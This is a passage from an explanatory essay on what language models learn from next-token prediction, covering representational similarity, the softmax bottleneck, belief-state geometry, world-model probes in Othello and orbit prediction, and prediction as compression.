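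This affects training, since the loss differs from the KL divergence only by a constant. Nielsen and colleagues prove that if every context in a dataset has a single continuation, two models can both come arbitrarily close to zero loss even though no linear map relates their hidden states. Most long contexts in a corpus occur only once, but a model that pools similar contexts has to divide its probability among several plausible tokens, and an error in the log-odds between plausible tokens raises the loss substantially. The counterexample is therefore a worst case for language, where the next word is often uncertain.

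Nielsen and colleagues also found dissimilar representations in practice. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, with hidden states of only two numbers. In one run, the images of trucks lay between those of cars and ships; in another, they lay between those of cars and horses. The two networks had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and the correlation between their hidden states was 0.55. However, their outputs also differed considerably, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so this evidence is less clear. In other experiments, on artificial data, wider networks learned more similar outputs and more similar representations.

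### A stricter measure of closeness

Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, show that a guarantee is possible if we compare logits instead of probabilities. First shift the logits in each context so that they average zero. Let D² be the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits, averaged over contexts. Then

correlation of hidden states ≥ 1 − D² / (dμ)

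where μ is the variance of the logits in the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. A small KL divergence implies a small D² only if no probability is ever too close to zero. If every probability in both models is at least τ, and τ is below 1/3, then

D² ≤ (4 (ln τ)² / τ) × KL

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can be at most 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL divergence of 0.01 nats would then guarantee only that D² is below about 234,000, a bound too loose to be useful.

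The difference matters for distillation, in which developers train a student model to imitate a teacher's outputs. Nielsen and colleagues trained some students to minimise the KL divergence from the teacher and others to match its logits.

| Data | Student's objective | Accuracy | Correlation with teacher's hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 7 labels | KL divergence | 99.9% | 0.58 |
| Artificial, 7 labels | squared logit distance | 99.9% | 0.999 |
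| CIFAR-100 photographs | KL divergence | 48.0% | 0.515 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | squared logit distance | 49.3% | 0.763 |

In a further test, linear probes could read attributes of birds, such as crest colour, from the teacher's hidden states. Probes on the KL-trained students identified these attributes barely better than chance, even though those students classified the birds well. Probes on the students trained on logits did far better.

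These results show that a student can produce good outputs without inheriting its teacher's concepts. They are weaker evidence about what happens when students match the teacher's outputs equally closely. On the artificial data and the birds, the students trained on logits had a lower KL divergence from the teacher than the students trained to minimise that divergence. Some of the difference in concepts may therefore be because the KL-trained students were worse copies overall. None of the experiments used language models.

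### The softmax bottleneck

The size of the hidden state also limits which distributions a model can produce. The model's log-probabilities form a table with a row for every context and a column for every token. The rank of a table is the number of separate patterns needed to build it, as in the singular value decomposition used earlier for robins and oaks. Each logit is a dot product of two vectors of length d, the size of the hidden state, so the table of logits has a rank of at most d. To turn logits into log-probabilities, softmax subtracts one number from each row, the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of that row's logits. This adds at most one pattern, so the table of log-probabilities has a rank of at most d + 1. For the smallest GPT-2, the table has about 50,000 columns but a rank of at most 769.

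This limit is called the softmax bottleneck. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proves that if the table of true log-probabilities has a rank higher than d + 1, the model must be wrong in at least one context, however good the rest of the network is. The paper conjectures that the table for natural language has a high rank, but nobody knows the true probabilities, so we can't check this directly.

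A model can choose the right word despite the bottleneck. Godey and Artzi point out that hidden states of two numbers are enough to make any token the most likely one and to give it almost exactly the right probability. Spreading probability over several words is harder. In a two-dimensional example, "tea" is at the top of a circle, "coffee" on the right, "cocoa" at the bottom and "milk" on the left. A hidden state pointing up makes "tea" nearly certain. But if "tea" and "cocoa" should be equally likely and the other two impossible, the hidden state can't point up or down at all, because "tea" and "cocoa" need equal logits. Both logits are then zero. The logits for "coffee" and "milk" are opposite numbers, so one of these words is at least as likely as "tea". A third dimension would solve the problem, but a large vocabulary has many more such combinations.

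*Why do small language models underperform?* (2024) measured how many dimensions are enough in practice by fitting new readouts of limited rank to the hidden states of trained models. Predictions became noticeably worse once the rank fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. Models with hidden states of several thousand numbers therefore probably lose little to the bottleneck, while the smallest GPT-2 may lose something.

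The bottleneck and linear identifiability are closely related. Because a context's log-probabilities can vary in only d independent ways, a few of them are enough to determine d hidden numbers. For the same reason, an outsider who collects log-probabilities for the whole vocabulary in enough contexts can work out d from the rank of the resulting table.

### The rank of longer predictions

The softmax bottleneck applies to one token at a time. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a much larger table that covers longer continuations. Each row corresponds to an opening piece of text, called a history, and each block of columns corresponds to a possible continuation, called a future. Where a row meets a block, the table contains the logits for the token that comes after the history and future together. The bottleneck limits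 each block to a rank of about d, but a table with n blocks could have a rank of up to nd.

Golowich and colleagues sampled up to 10,000 histories and as many futures from ordinary text, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. In a wide range of open models, the strength of the i-th strongest pattern was roughly proportional to 1/i^α, with α slightly above ½ (0.536 for the 7-billion-weight OLMo).

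The total squared size of the table is proportional to the sum of 1/i^(2α), which stays finite as the table grows only if α is above ½. Then, for any chosen accuracy, a fixed number of patterns can approximate the table, no matter how many histories and futures we add. But that number can be enormous when α is close to ½. If the power law held exactly with α = 0.536, capturing half the squared size of an unlimited table would take roughly 9,000 patterns, and capturing 90% would take tens of trillions. "Approximately low-rank" fairly describes how the table behaves as it grows, but it doesn't mean that a handful of patterns is enough.

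The structure comes from training. In a 1-billion-weight OLMo before training, α was about 0.374, well below the threshold, although the softmax bottleneck applied to that model too. Early in training, the error of a low-rank approximation dropped sharply, and then it slowly rose. Golowich and colleagues leave the reason open, but the order in which models learn may be part of it. A model that has learned little beyond the frequencies of words and word pairs predicts mainly from the last token of the future, so the rows for all histories are nearly the same. The rows become more varied as the model learns to use earlier text.

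### Do different models converge?

The theorems don't fix the distances between representations or which representations are neighbours, yet both are often similar across different networks. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, and even on different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances.

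The main evidence comes from comparing nearest neighbours. Researchers give a vision model a set of pictures and a language model their captions. For each picture, they list the other pictures whose hidden states are closest to it, and they do the same for its caption. The two lists overlap if, for example, a heron picture has pictures of a stork and a flamingo among its neighbours, and the heron caption has the captions of those same two pictures among its own. Better models tend to have more overlap. Linear identifiability can't explain this agreement, because a vision model and a language model have different outputs, so the explanation must lie in the data or the training.

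Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it. Wider and deeper networks can get higher similarity scores even when they have nothing in common. For instance, with 1,000 examples and 1,000 numbers per hidden state, a linear map can usually match two sets of random vectors. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the examples so that pictures and captions no longer correspond, then recalculate the scores. They count only the amount by which the real score exceeds the shuffled ones as evidence of similarity.

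After this correction, the convergence in measures of overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still matched on which examples are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. Gröger and colleagues propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local neighbourhoods.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reached a similar result with 204 pairs of models. When it required the two models to agree closely on how similar examples are to each other, the corrected alignment fell substantially and the advantage of larger vision models faded. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that a model's performance is linked to its similarity to other models only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

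I think the weaker hypothesis is well supported but much less remarkable. Two systems can both represent herons as more like storks than like tractors without sharing a detailed picture of the world. Statistics shared by text and images might be enough to produce that match, just as word co-occurrence arranges the representations of the months in a circle.

### The same picture from two networks

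Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, challenge the assumption that better outputs imply better internal representations. They propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured if the network stores what should be one piece of information in separate, redundant parts, and entangled if behaviours that should be independent affect each other.

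Kumar and colleagues' evidence comes from small networks that draw pictures. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and computes its colour, so a finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures over many generations by choosing the ones they liked. The researchers trained other networks by gradient descent to draw the same pictures, then compared the internal representations of the two groups.

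*Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the comparison for a butterfly. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so we can draw those values as a picture. In the network trained by gradient descent, these pictures were asymmetric, full of fine detail and unrelated to the main parts of the butterfly. Kumar and colleagues concluded that the evolved network instead had a "unified factored representation", partly from what happened when they varied its weights. Changing a single weight in an evolved network can open and close a skull's mouth, turn a butterfly into a fly or remove an apple's stem.

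This convincingly shows that very different internals can produce the same outputs. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) notes that such differences may appear only when someone intervenes in the network, not in ordinary tests. But a pixel's colour is only three numbers, while a language model computes tens of thousands of log-probabilities in each context, and these constrain its final hidden state far more. So the argument applies better to a language model's earlier layers than to its last one.

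It is also hard to treat gradient descent as the cause, because the two groups of networks differ in their goals as well as their training method. The evolved networks didn't have to reproduce a fixed target, since people kept whatever looked interesting. Pictures of single neurons can also mislead. If one neuron responded to the wings and another to the colours, rotating the hidden space would mix both into every neuron, although linear probes could still separate them.

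*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) tests whether the internal organisation has practical benefits. It trains evolved and conventional networks on variations of a picture, and reports that the well-organised ones are less likely to forget what they learned before. However, four of its tasks favour the evolved networks, because the variations were made by changing one weight in the evolved network, so that network already has a weight that controls the change it has to learn.

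The Platonic hypothesis and the argument about fractured representations can both be true of the same model. Neighbour overlap measures whether networks treat the same inputs as similar, but not how their neurons and weights produce that similarity. A language model could represent herons as similar to storks, as other models do, and still store its knowledge of herons in several disconnected pieces. An edit that corrected a mistake about herons in one kind of sentence might then leave the same mistake in another.

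## Does good prediction require tracking the situation behind the text?

Suppose a coin lands heads either 80% or 20% of the time, and both possibilities are equally likely at first. After two heads, Bayes' rule gives the first possibility a probability of

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 0.94

The chance of heads on the next toss is then 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76. The probabilities 0.94 and 0.06 form a belief state, an ideal predictor's probabilities over the hidden conditions that could have produced the sequence so far. The belief state contains all the information from past tosses that helps predict future ones. Three heads and one tail, in any order, lead to the same belief state as two heads, so the predictor doesn't need to distinguish between them.

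Text also depends on hidden conditions, such as who is speaking, where the characters in a story are, and how much the author knows. In 2023, Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, argued that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that produced it. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, quote him and turn his remark into a precise hypothesis. To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must distinguish any two preceding passages that lead to different probabilities for future text. The idea is older than language models. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) traces a version of it in reinforcement learning to Åström's 1965 work.

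### Same next token, different future

Two pasts can have the same next-token probabilities and still need different belief states. One of Shai and colleagues' examples is a process that repeats three steps: write 0, write 1, then write 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts reading at an unknown step might see either of these:

| Tokens seen | What the process does next | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after it |
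|---|---|---|---|
| 01 | The random step | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | "Write 0" or "write 1", equally likely | 50% | 1 |

Two pasts can give the same next-token probabilities but require opposite predictions one token later. A predictor that kept only those probabilities would treat the two pasts alike and have no basis for choosing between the later predictions. The same can happen in stories. Whether a character hid the key in a drawer or in a jar may not affect the next word, but it affects what the text is likely to say when someone goes to look for the key.

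Some networks, such as LSTMs, read one token at a time and keep only a summary of what they have read. A theorem establishes that such a network can predict as well as possible only if its summary contains all the information in the past that bears on the future. A transformer doesn't have to keep a summary, because attention can return to earlier positions at every step. In principle, it could work out a detail of the situation, such as where a key is, only when it needs to. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's implications for transformers are much less obvious, so they tested experimentally whether transformers also represent this information.

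### A triangle of beliefs

The main experiment in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) uses a process called Mess3, which has three hidden conditions and three tokens, A, B and C. Each condition favours one token. In the version used, the favoured token appears 60% of the time and the other two 20% each. From one token to the next, the process has a 70% chance of staying in the same condition and a 15% chance of switching to each of the others.

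An ideal predictor updates its belief state after every token by the rule

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η is the row of current probabilities. The matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ contains, for each pair of conditions, the probability that the process moves from the first to the second and produces token x. Multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the results, so the division makes the new probabilities sum to 1. For this version of Mess3, the first few beliefs are:

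| Tokens seen | Condition favouring A | Condition favouring B | Condition favouring C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| AB | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.17 |
| BA | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.17 |

We can draw each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty that the process is in one of its three conditions. Each of the three possible tokens squeezes the triangle and moves it toward one corner. Repeating these moves in every possible order produces a fractal, a pattern that contains smaller copies of itself. The predictor can be in infinitely many belief states even though the process has only three conditions.

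Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict Mess3 sequences without ever showing it the hidden conditions. They then fitted a linear map to the belief states they had calculated from the model's final 64-number residual stream vectors, the term in this field for the vectors that pass from layer to layer. The mapped points formed the predicted fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and a map fitted on 20% of the data also worked on the other 80%. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the contexts, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the fitting procedure alone did not produce the fractal.

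The fractal is weaker evidence than it looks that the model represents belief states. In Mess3, an exact linear map connects the belief states with the next-token probabilities. The final hidden state has to determine those probabilities anyway, so probing it can't distinguish a model that represents beliefs from one that represents only its next prediction.

A second process distinguishes between the two explanations. It generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. This process has 36 belief states, many of which share the same next-token probabilities. In a transformer trained on it, the distances between hidden states closely followed the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and only weakly followed the differences in next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

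The researchers couldn't read these belief states from any single layer, including the final one, but they could when they combined the vectors from all the layers. This makes sense because the model's readout needs only the next-token probabilities. The linear form isn't inevitable either, since someone built a transformer by hand that solves this task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly.

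Piotrowski and colleagues examined how a transformer computes beliefs in Mess3. The transformer can't apply the update rule one token at a time, because attention processes all the earlier positions in parallel. In their trained model, each earlier token added a correction to the starting belief. In the version above, the correction is multiplied by 0.55 for each step back. For the sequence AB, adding the corrections gives 0.35, 0.53 and 0.13, close to the exact 0.32, 0.51 and 0.17. In the trained model, the rest of the layer then moved these approximate beliefs close to the exact ones.

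### Larger processes and ordinary text

Natural language has many hidden variables at once, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. With 100 variables of three values each, a belief state over all the combinations would need about 5 × 10⁴⁷ numbers. Tracking a separate belief about each variable would need only 200.

Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers track several processes jointly or separately. They ran five small processes side by side and merged their outputs into single tokens from a vocabulary of 432, with nothing to indicate that a token had five parts. A joint belief state would vary in 242 dimensions, and five separate ones would vary in 10 in total. In the trained model, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the hidden states, whereas joint beliefs would have needed 135.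 The model also represented the five beliefs in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

Separate beliefs lose information if the variables are correlated given the text. The researchers created such correlations by replacing some tokens with random ones. The models still settled on about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and later expanded to more only when there was a lot of noise. Shai and colleagues call this a bias toward factoring. It may be another case of networks learning the simplest strong patterns first. As in Mess3, each belief in these experiments corresponded exactly to a next-token distribution, so the experiments show how models organise predictive information but not whether they keep more than they need to predict the next token.

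Large language models can form belief states for processes they have never been trained on. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden processes, most of them newly invented. Without further training, the models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. After that, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of processes, the hidden states contained more information about the belief states than the next-token probabilities could explain.

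Balcells and colleagues also changed the hidden states at the last ten positions to represent a different belief. The models' predictions moved toward those the new belief implied, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. However, changing a belief also changes the next-token probabilities it implies, and that change could explain the effect. Whether the extra information influences later predictions is unresolved. Although the researchers had chosen processes that the models could predict well, the largest Qwen model typically predicted only about as accurately as a rule that uses the last three to five letters.

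None of the text discussed so far was natural language. In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a hidden variable to ordinary prose. While a Gemma model wrote, Jerpelea pushed its hidden states in one of eight unrelated directions, each assigned a place on a ring. At each token, the direction stayed the same with 95% probability and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on the ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer from scratch to predict the resulting text.

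Jerpelea controlled the variable, so the ideal belief state could be calculated for every token. A probe on the small model recovered it with an R² of 0.49 and identified the active direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal predictor and 12.5% for chance. A probe on a control model, trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. So most of the result comes from recognising the current direction by its effect on the words. The remaining 0.08 probably comes from having learned the ring, since the two models did equally well before the first switch in each document, where that can't help.

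In real text, nobody knows the hidden variables in advance. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma 2 9B for groups of features whose activity formed triangles or similar shapes with more corners. In 5 of 13 candidates, position within the shape predicted some next-token probabilities better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. One of the five seems to track whether the text is in the first, second or third person. It was the only one that also scored high when Levinson tried to steer the model with it, and its score (0.42) was not far above the best random group's (0.36). Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

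The perpendicular separation of variables in the artificial experiments may not carry over to language either. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) describes variables that occupy overlapping parts of the space.

### What counts as a world model

A belief state summarises what a text implies about its source. Many researchers ask the related question of whether a model has a "world model", but they use the term in different ways. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, propose a definition that experiments can test. Let w be the state of the world, α(w) the text it gives rise to, and f(α(w)) the hidden state that a network computes from that text. The network contains a world model if there are two simple functions, φ and g, such that

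g(f(α(w))) = φ(w)

For example, φ could pick out which room a key is in and g could be a linear probe. The equation then requires the probe to read the correct room from the network's hidden state. Both functions must be simple, because a sufficiently complicated g could compute the room itself even if the network had not.

Two further conditions rule out trivial cases. The world model is learned only if no equally simple function could determine the room directly from the input. And the network uses the world model only if the network's output depends on it.

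The definition concerns what is inside a network, so accurate predictions aren't enough to meet it. Li and colleagues point out that a program could predict the next board position in tic-tac-toe perfectly by looking up the sequence of moves in a table, and it would be unhelpful to say that such a program models the game.

*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal et al., 2026) reserves the term "world model" for systems that also represent how actions change the state. It reports that, in a game with written rules, agents trained by reinforcement learning had a win rate of about 79%, compared with 11% for language models. But the agents received the game's state directly, while the language models had to infer it from text, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether a language model can learn to track a state.

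### Places, dates and Othello

In 2023, Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 models as the models processed the names of places and historical figures. The probes could estimate latitudes, longitudes and dates. This was influential evidence that predicting text teaches a model about the world, but it is less clear that the model's map of places meets the "learned" condition. Li and colleagues note that tables of word co-occurrence already contain a rough linear model of geography, so simple word statistics may explain much of the map, as with the months of the year. The map also isn't evidence that a model tracks a situation, because a city's location doesn't change during a text.

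Othello is a better test because the situation changes with every move. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move flips every line of opposing discs trapped between the new disc and another of the same colour, so a disc can change colour many times. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT on lists of moves that named only the square played. The model learned to predict legal moves, and small neural-network probes could read the colour of the disc on each square from its hidden states.

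The researchers then edited the hidden states so that the probe would read a disc as the opposite colour. The model's predictions mostly shifted to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when that board could never arise in a real game. This is good evidence that the model used the representation.

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could recover the board state if they labeled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white. This strengthened the evidence, but also showed how much a probe's success depends on the labels the researcher chooses.

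Later work questioned how coherent the model's calculation is. A 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues found that an Othello model relied on a "bag of heuristics", many separate rules that each handle a limited set of cases. Such rules could still produce a world model under Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition, which doesn't restrict how the network computes the board. But they are more likely to fail on boards unlike those in training.

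### Good predictions without a coherent map

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) tests a model's coherence using only its predictions. It uses transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. A coherent model should allow exactly the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection with the same destination still ahead, and at least one different continuation after routes that end in different situations.

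The models almost always suggested legal turns, but their predictions didn't correspond to a consistent map. The street plan that researchers reconstructed from these predictions contained streets that don't exist. One model, trained on random routes, scored 100% on the first requirement when tested only on the next turn, but 50% when tested on longer continuations. Matching next-token predictions had hidden the model's failure to recognise that two situations were the same, whereas in the earlier example they hid a difference between situations.

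Forced detours also exposed failures that ordinary tests had missed. The paper repeats this test with two Othello models, replacing some of their moves with other legal ones. A model trained on artificial games still made almost no illegal moves, while a model trained on championship games failed immediately. The first model probably did better because it had seen a much wider range of situations, since artificial games can include many boards that skilled players would avoid. Cross-entropy loss is an average over the corpus, so training does little to correct errors in situations that the corpus rarely contains. If one token in 10,000 follows a detour and a mistaken map adds 3 nats to the loss on that token, the average loss rises by only 0.0003 nats.

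In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask whether a model trained to predict planetary orbits learns Newton's laws. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of coordinates. It predicted planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

They then trained the model further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The model predicted the forces in our solar system poorly. They also trained it on forces from 10,000 systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. They got a different formula for each sample of systems, including one proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)),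 which doesn't depend on distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a network that received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

### The inductive-bias probe

The force experiment is one use of a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe. Many rules can fit a small set of examples, and a network's inductive bias is its tendency to learn some of these rules rather than others. If a network has learned a particular world model, it should tend to learn rules that depend only on the state of that world.

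One of their tests uses a line with five positions. A token moves the walker left, moves it right or leaves it in place. Starting from the first position, "right, left" and "stay, stay" both end there. The researchers assign a random label, 0 or 1, to every position and train the model on a few labelled sequences. They repeat this with many labellings and then ask two questions:

- Does the model give the same label to sequences that end in the same position?
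- Does it tend to give different labels, across the many labellings, to sequences that end in different positions?

Both scores are 1 for perfect performance and 0 for an uninformative model. The transformer scored 0.48 on the first question and 0.68 on the second, although its top prediction for the next move was always legal. An LSTM scored much higher, at 0.78 and 0.92. On Othello, the pretrained transformer scored 0.70 on the first question, about the same as a transformer with no pretraining, and scored lower than that transformer on the second.

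Vafa and colleagues found that models tended to group together situations with the same legal next moves. For instance, the three middle positions on the line all allow the same moves. When the researchers trained Mamba models to draw the Othello board, the drawings often contained errors, but the incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The models had recovered "enough of" the board to predict the next move.

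This is less than the belief-state argument requires of an ideal predictor, because boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves later. But a transformer can reread the list of moves each turn and recalculate what it needs, so it can predict well without forming a complete picture of the board that is easy to use for other tasks. This also fits the random-bits experiment, in which the belief state was spread across the layers and missing from the last one.

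The probe measures what a model learns from further training, which depends on the training method as well as on the hidden states. A model could represent the board and use it to choose moves, yet learn a new task by a shortcut. The results are therefore stronger evidence about whether a world model is reusable than about whether one exists. Vafa and colleagues regard the focus on new tasks as a strength, since people use these models for new tasks, and they found that models with better scores learned other functions of the Othello board more easily.

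A separate problem with the orbit experiment is that predicting the orbits required almost no information about the planets' masses, even though the force depends on them. A heavier planet feels a stronger pull but is also harder to move, so its mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun. The simulation also left out the planets' pull on one another, which might have revealed their masses. This doesn't explain every failure, because the force always points toward the sun, and the model had the sun's position.

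Predicting these orbits doesn't require Newton's laws. Kepler used ellipses to predict planetary positions very accurately decades before Newton explained why orbits are elliptical. A belief state needs to include only what affects future observations, which here means the shape of the orbit, the planet's place on it and its speed. Two theories that always lead to the same predictions have the same loss. The deeper theory could have a lower loss only if the corpus also contained problems for which the two theories give different predictions.

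### Can prediction demand more than the writers' ability?

Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that predicting text can be harder than writing it. A scientist can copy the results of an experiment into a paper, but a perfect predictor would have to anticipate those results as far as the preceding text allows. The training task can therefore reward abilities beyond those of humans.

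This asymmetry has mathematical support. Shai and colleagues explain that predicting a process typically takes a larger mechanism than generating it. A program that generates Mess3 only has to store which of three states it is in, while a program that predicts Mess3 has to distinguish among infinitely many possible belief states.

Arithmetic provides a simple example. Imagine documents in which a writer picks two prime numbers at random, multiplies them and writes the product first, as in "2,021 = 43 × 47". The writer only multiplies, but a predictor has to factorise 2,021 to know what comes after the equals sign. Suppose that the primes have two digits and each number is one token. There are 21 such primes, so the loss for the first factor depends on how much the predictor can work out:

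| What the predictor can do | Remaining options for the first factor | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only that it is a two-digit prime | 21 | 3.04 |
| Also sees that a number below 21 would be too small | 17 | 2.83 |
| Factorises the product | 2 | 0.69 |

(The last loss isn't zero because the writer might have put either prime first.) Each improvement in ability lowers the loss, even the small one in the second row, so training can reward a model for partly learning a skill that the writer never needed.

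But the reward doesn't guarantee that the model learns the skill. If the primes have 500 digits, an ordinary computer can still produce the document easily, but nobody knows a practical way to factorise the product. The best feasible strategy is to spread the probability over all the primes that could be the first factor, which gives a loss of about 1,140 nats. A predictor with unlimited computing power would have a loss of only 0.69 nats. The proof that the true probabilities have the lowest loss still holds, but no real network could compute them.

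Spreading probability in this way can be perfectly calibrated, like giving each of 365 dates an equal chance of being a stranger's birthday. Unlike the birthday, the answer is already in the text, but the predictor can't work it out. Base models seem to face a milder form of this problem in mathematics, where they can't predict which answer most of their chains of thought will reach. A transformer runs a fixed number of layers before each token, even when the writer may have spent an hour on the next line.

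Yudkowsky is therefore right that reaching the lowest possible loss can require more ability than the writers have, and his argument doesn't depend on how models work inside. But it describes the target of training, and we can infer little from it about how close a network will get. That depends partly on how the text is arranged. If the same writer put the factors first, as in "43 × 47 = 2,021", the predictor would only have to multiply.

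## In what sense is prediction compression?

A lossless compressor rewrites a file in fewer bits, from which another program can restore every character. No compressor can shrink every file, so it has to give short codes to likely files and longer ones to unlikely files. A language model's probabilities indicate which texts are likely. Arithmetic coding turns those probabilities into codes, and the length of the compressed text is almost exactly the model's total loss on it.

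### Arithmetic coding

Arithmetic coding gives each possible text its own interval between 0 and 1. The encoder starts with the whole interval and reads the text one token at a time. At each step, it divides the current interval among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities, then keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. The table shows how this works for "She drank tea", with the options in alphabetical order.

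| Token | Options and their probabilities | Interval kept | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| She | He 0.5, She 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 |
| drank | ate 0.4, drank 0.25, slept 0.35 | 0.7 to 0.825 | 0.125 |
| tea | tea 0.8, water 0.2 | 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.1 |

The final width, 0.1, is the product of the three probabilities. No other text's interval overlaps this one, so any number between 0.7 and 0.8 identifies the text. The encoder takes the midpoint, 0.75, which is 0.11000… in binary, and stores the digits 11000. Every number that begins with these five digits lies between 0.75 and 0.78125, inside the interval, so the code identifies the text whatever digits follow it in the file.

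The decoder runs the same model. Since 0.75 is in the upper half, the first token must be "She". The decoder gives "She" to the model, divides the interval as the encoder did, and finds 0.75 in the part for "drank". The next division gives "tea".

Each extra binary digit halves the range of numbers a code can stand for, so a text with a narrower interval needs a longer code. If the model gives text x a probability of Q(x), the code has

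⌈−log₂ Q(x)⌉ + 1 bits

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Here −log₂ 0.1 is 3.3, so the code has 4 + 1 = 5 bits. The three tokens contribute 1, 2 and 0.3 bits, which are simply their losses measured in bits. Rounding and the extra bit add at most 2 bits to the whole text, however long it is. Averaged over texts from the true distribution P, this gives

H(P, Q) ≤ expected code length ≤ H(P, Q) + 2

The expected code length therefore equals the expected training loss to within 2 bits per text. For example, a loss of 2 nats per token is about 2.9 bits per token, so a text of 1,000 tokens would take about 2,900 bits, or 360 bytes. If the tokens average four bytes each, that is 9% of the original size.

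The encoder and decoder have to compute exactly the same probabilities, which is hard on real hardware because rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, give an example in 16-bit arithmetic, where (2048 + 1) − 2048 is 0 because 2049 rounds to 2048, while 2048 + (1 − 2048) is 1. Graphics processors may add the same numbers in a different order when they process a block of tokens instead of a single one. If this makes the decoder choose one wrong token, the error corrupts everything after it.

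### How well language models compress

*Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) tested this method on a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. It compared language models with two general-purpose compressors, gzip and LZMA2, and with PNG, which is designed for images, and FLAC, which is designed for audio. The table shows the compressed size as a percentage of the original. The last column includes the model's weights in the compressed size, at two bytes per weight.

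| Compressor | Text | Images | Speech | Text, counting the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% | 32.3% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% | 23.0% |
| PNG | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% | 42.9% |
| FLAC | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% | 89.5% |
| Transformer, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% | 17.7% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% | 1,408.9% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% | 14,008.3% |

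(The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla on images and speech, 43.4% and 16.4%.)

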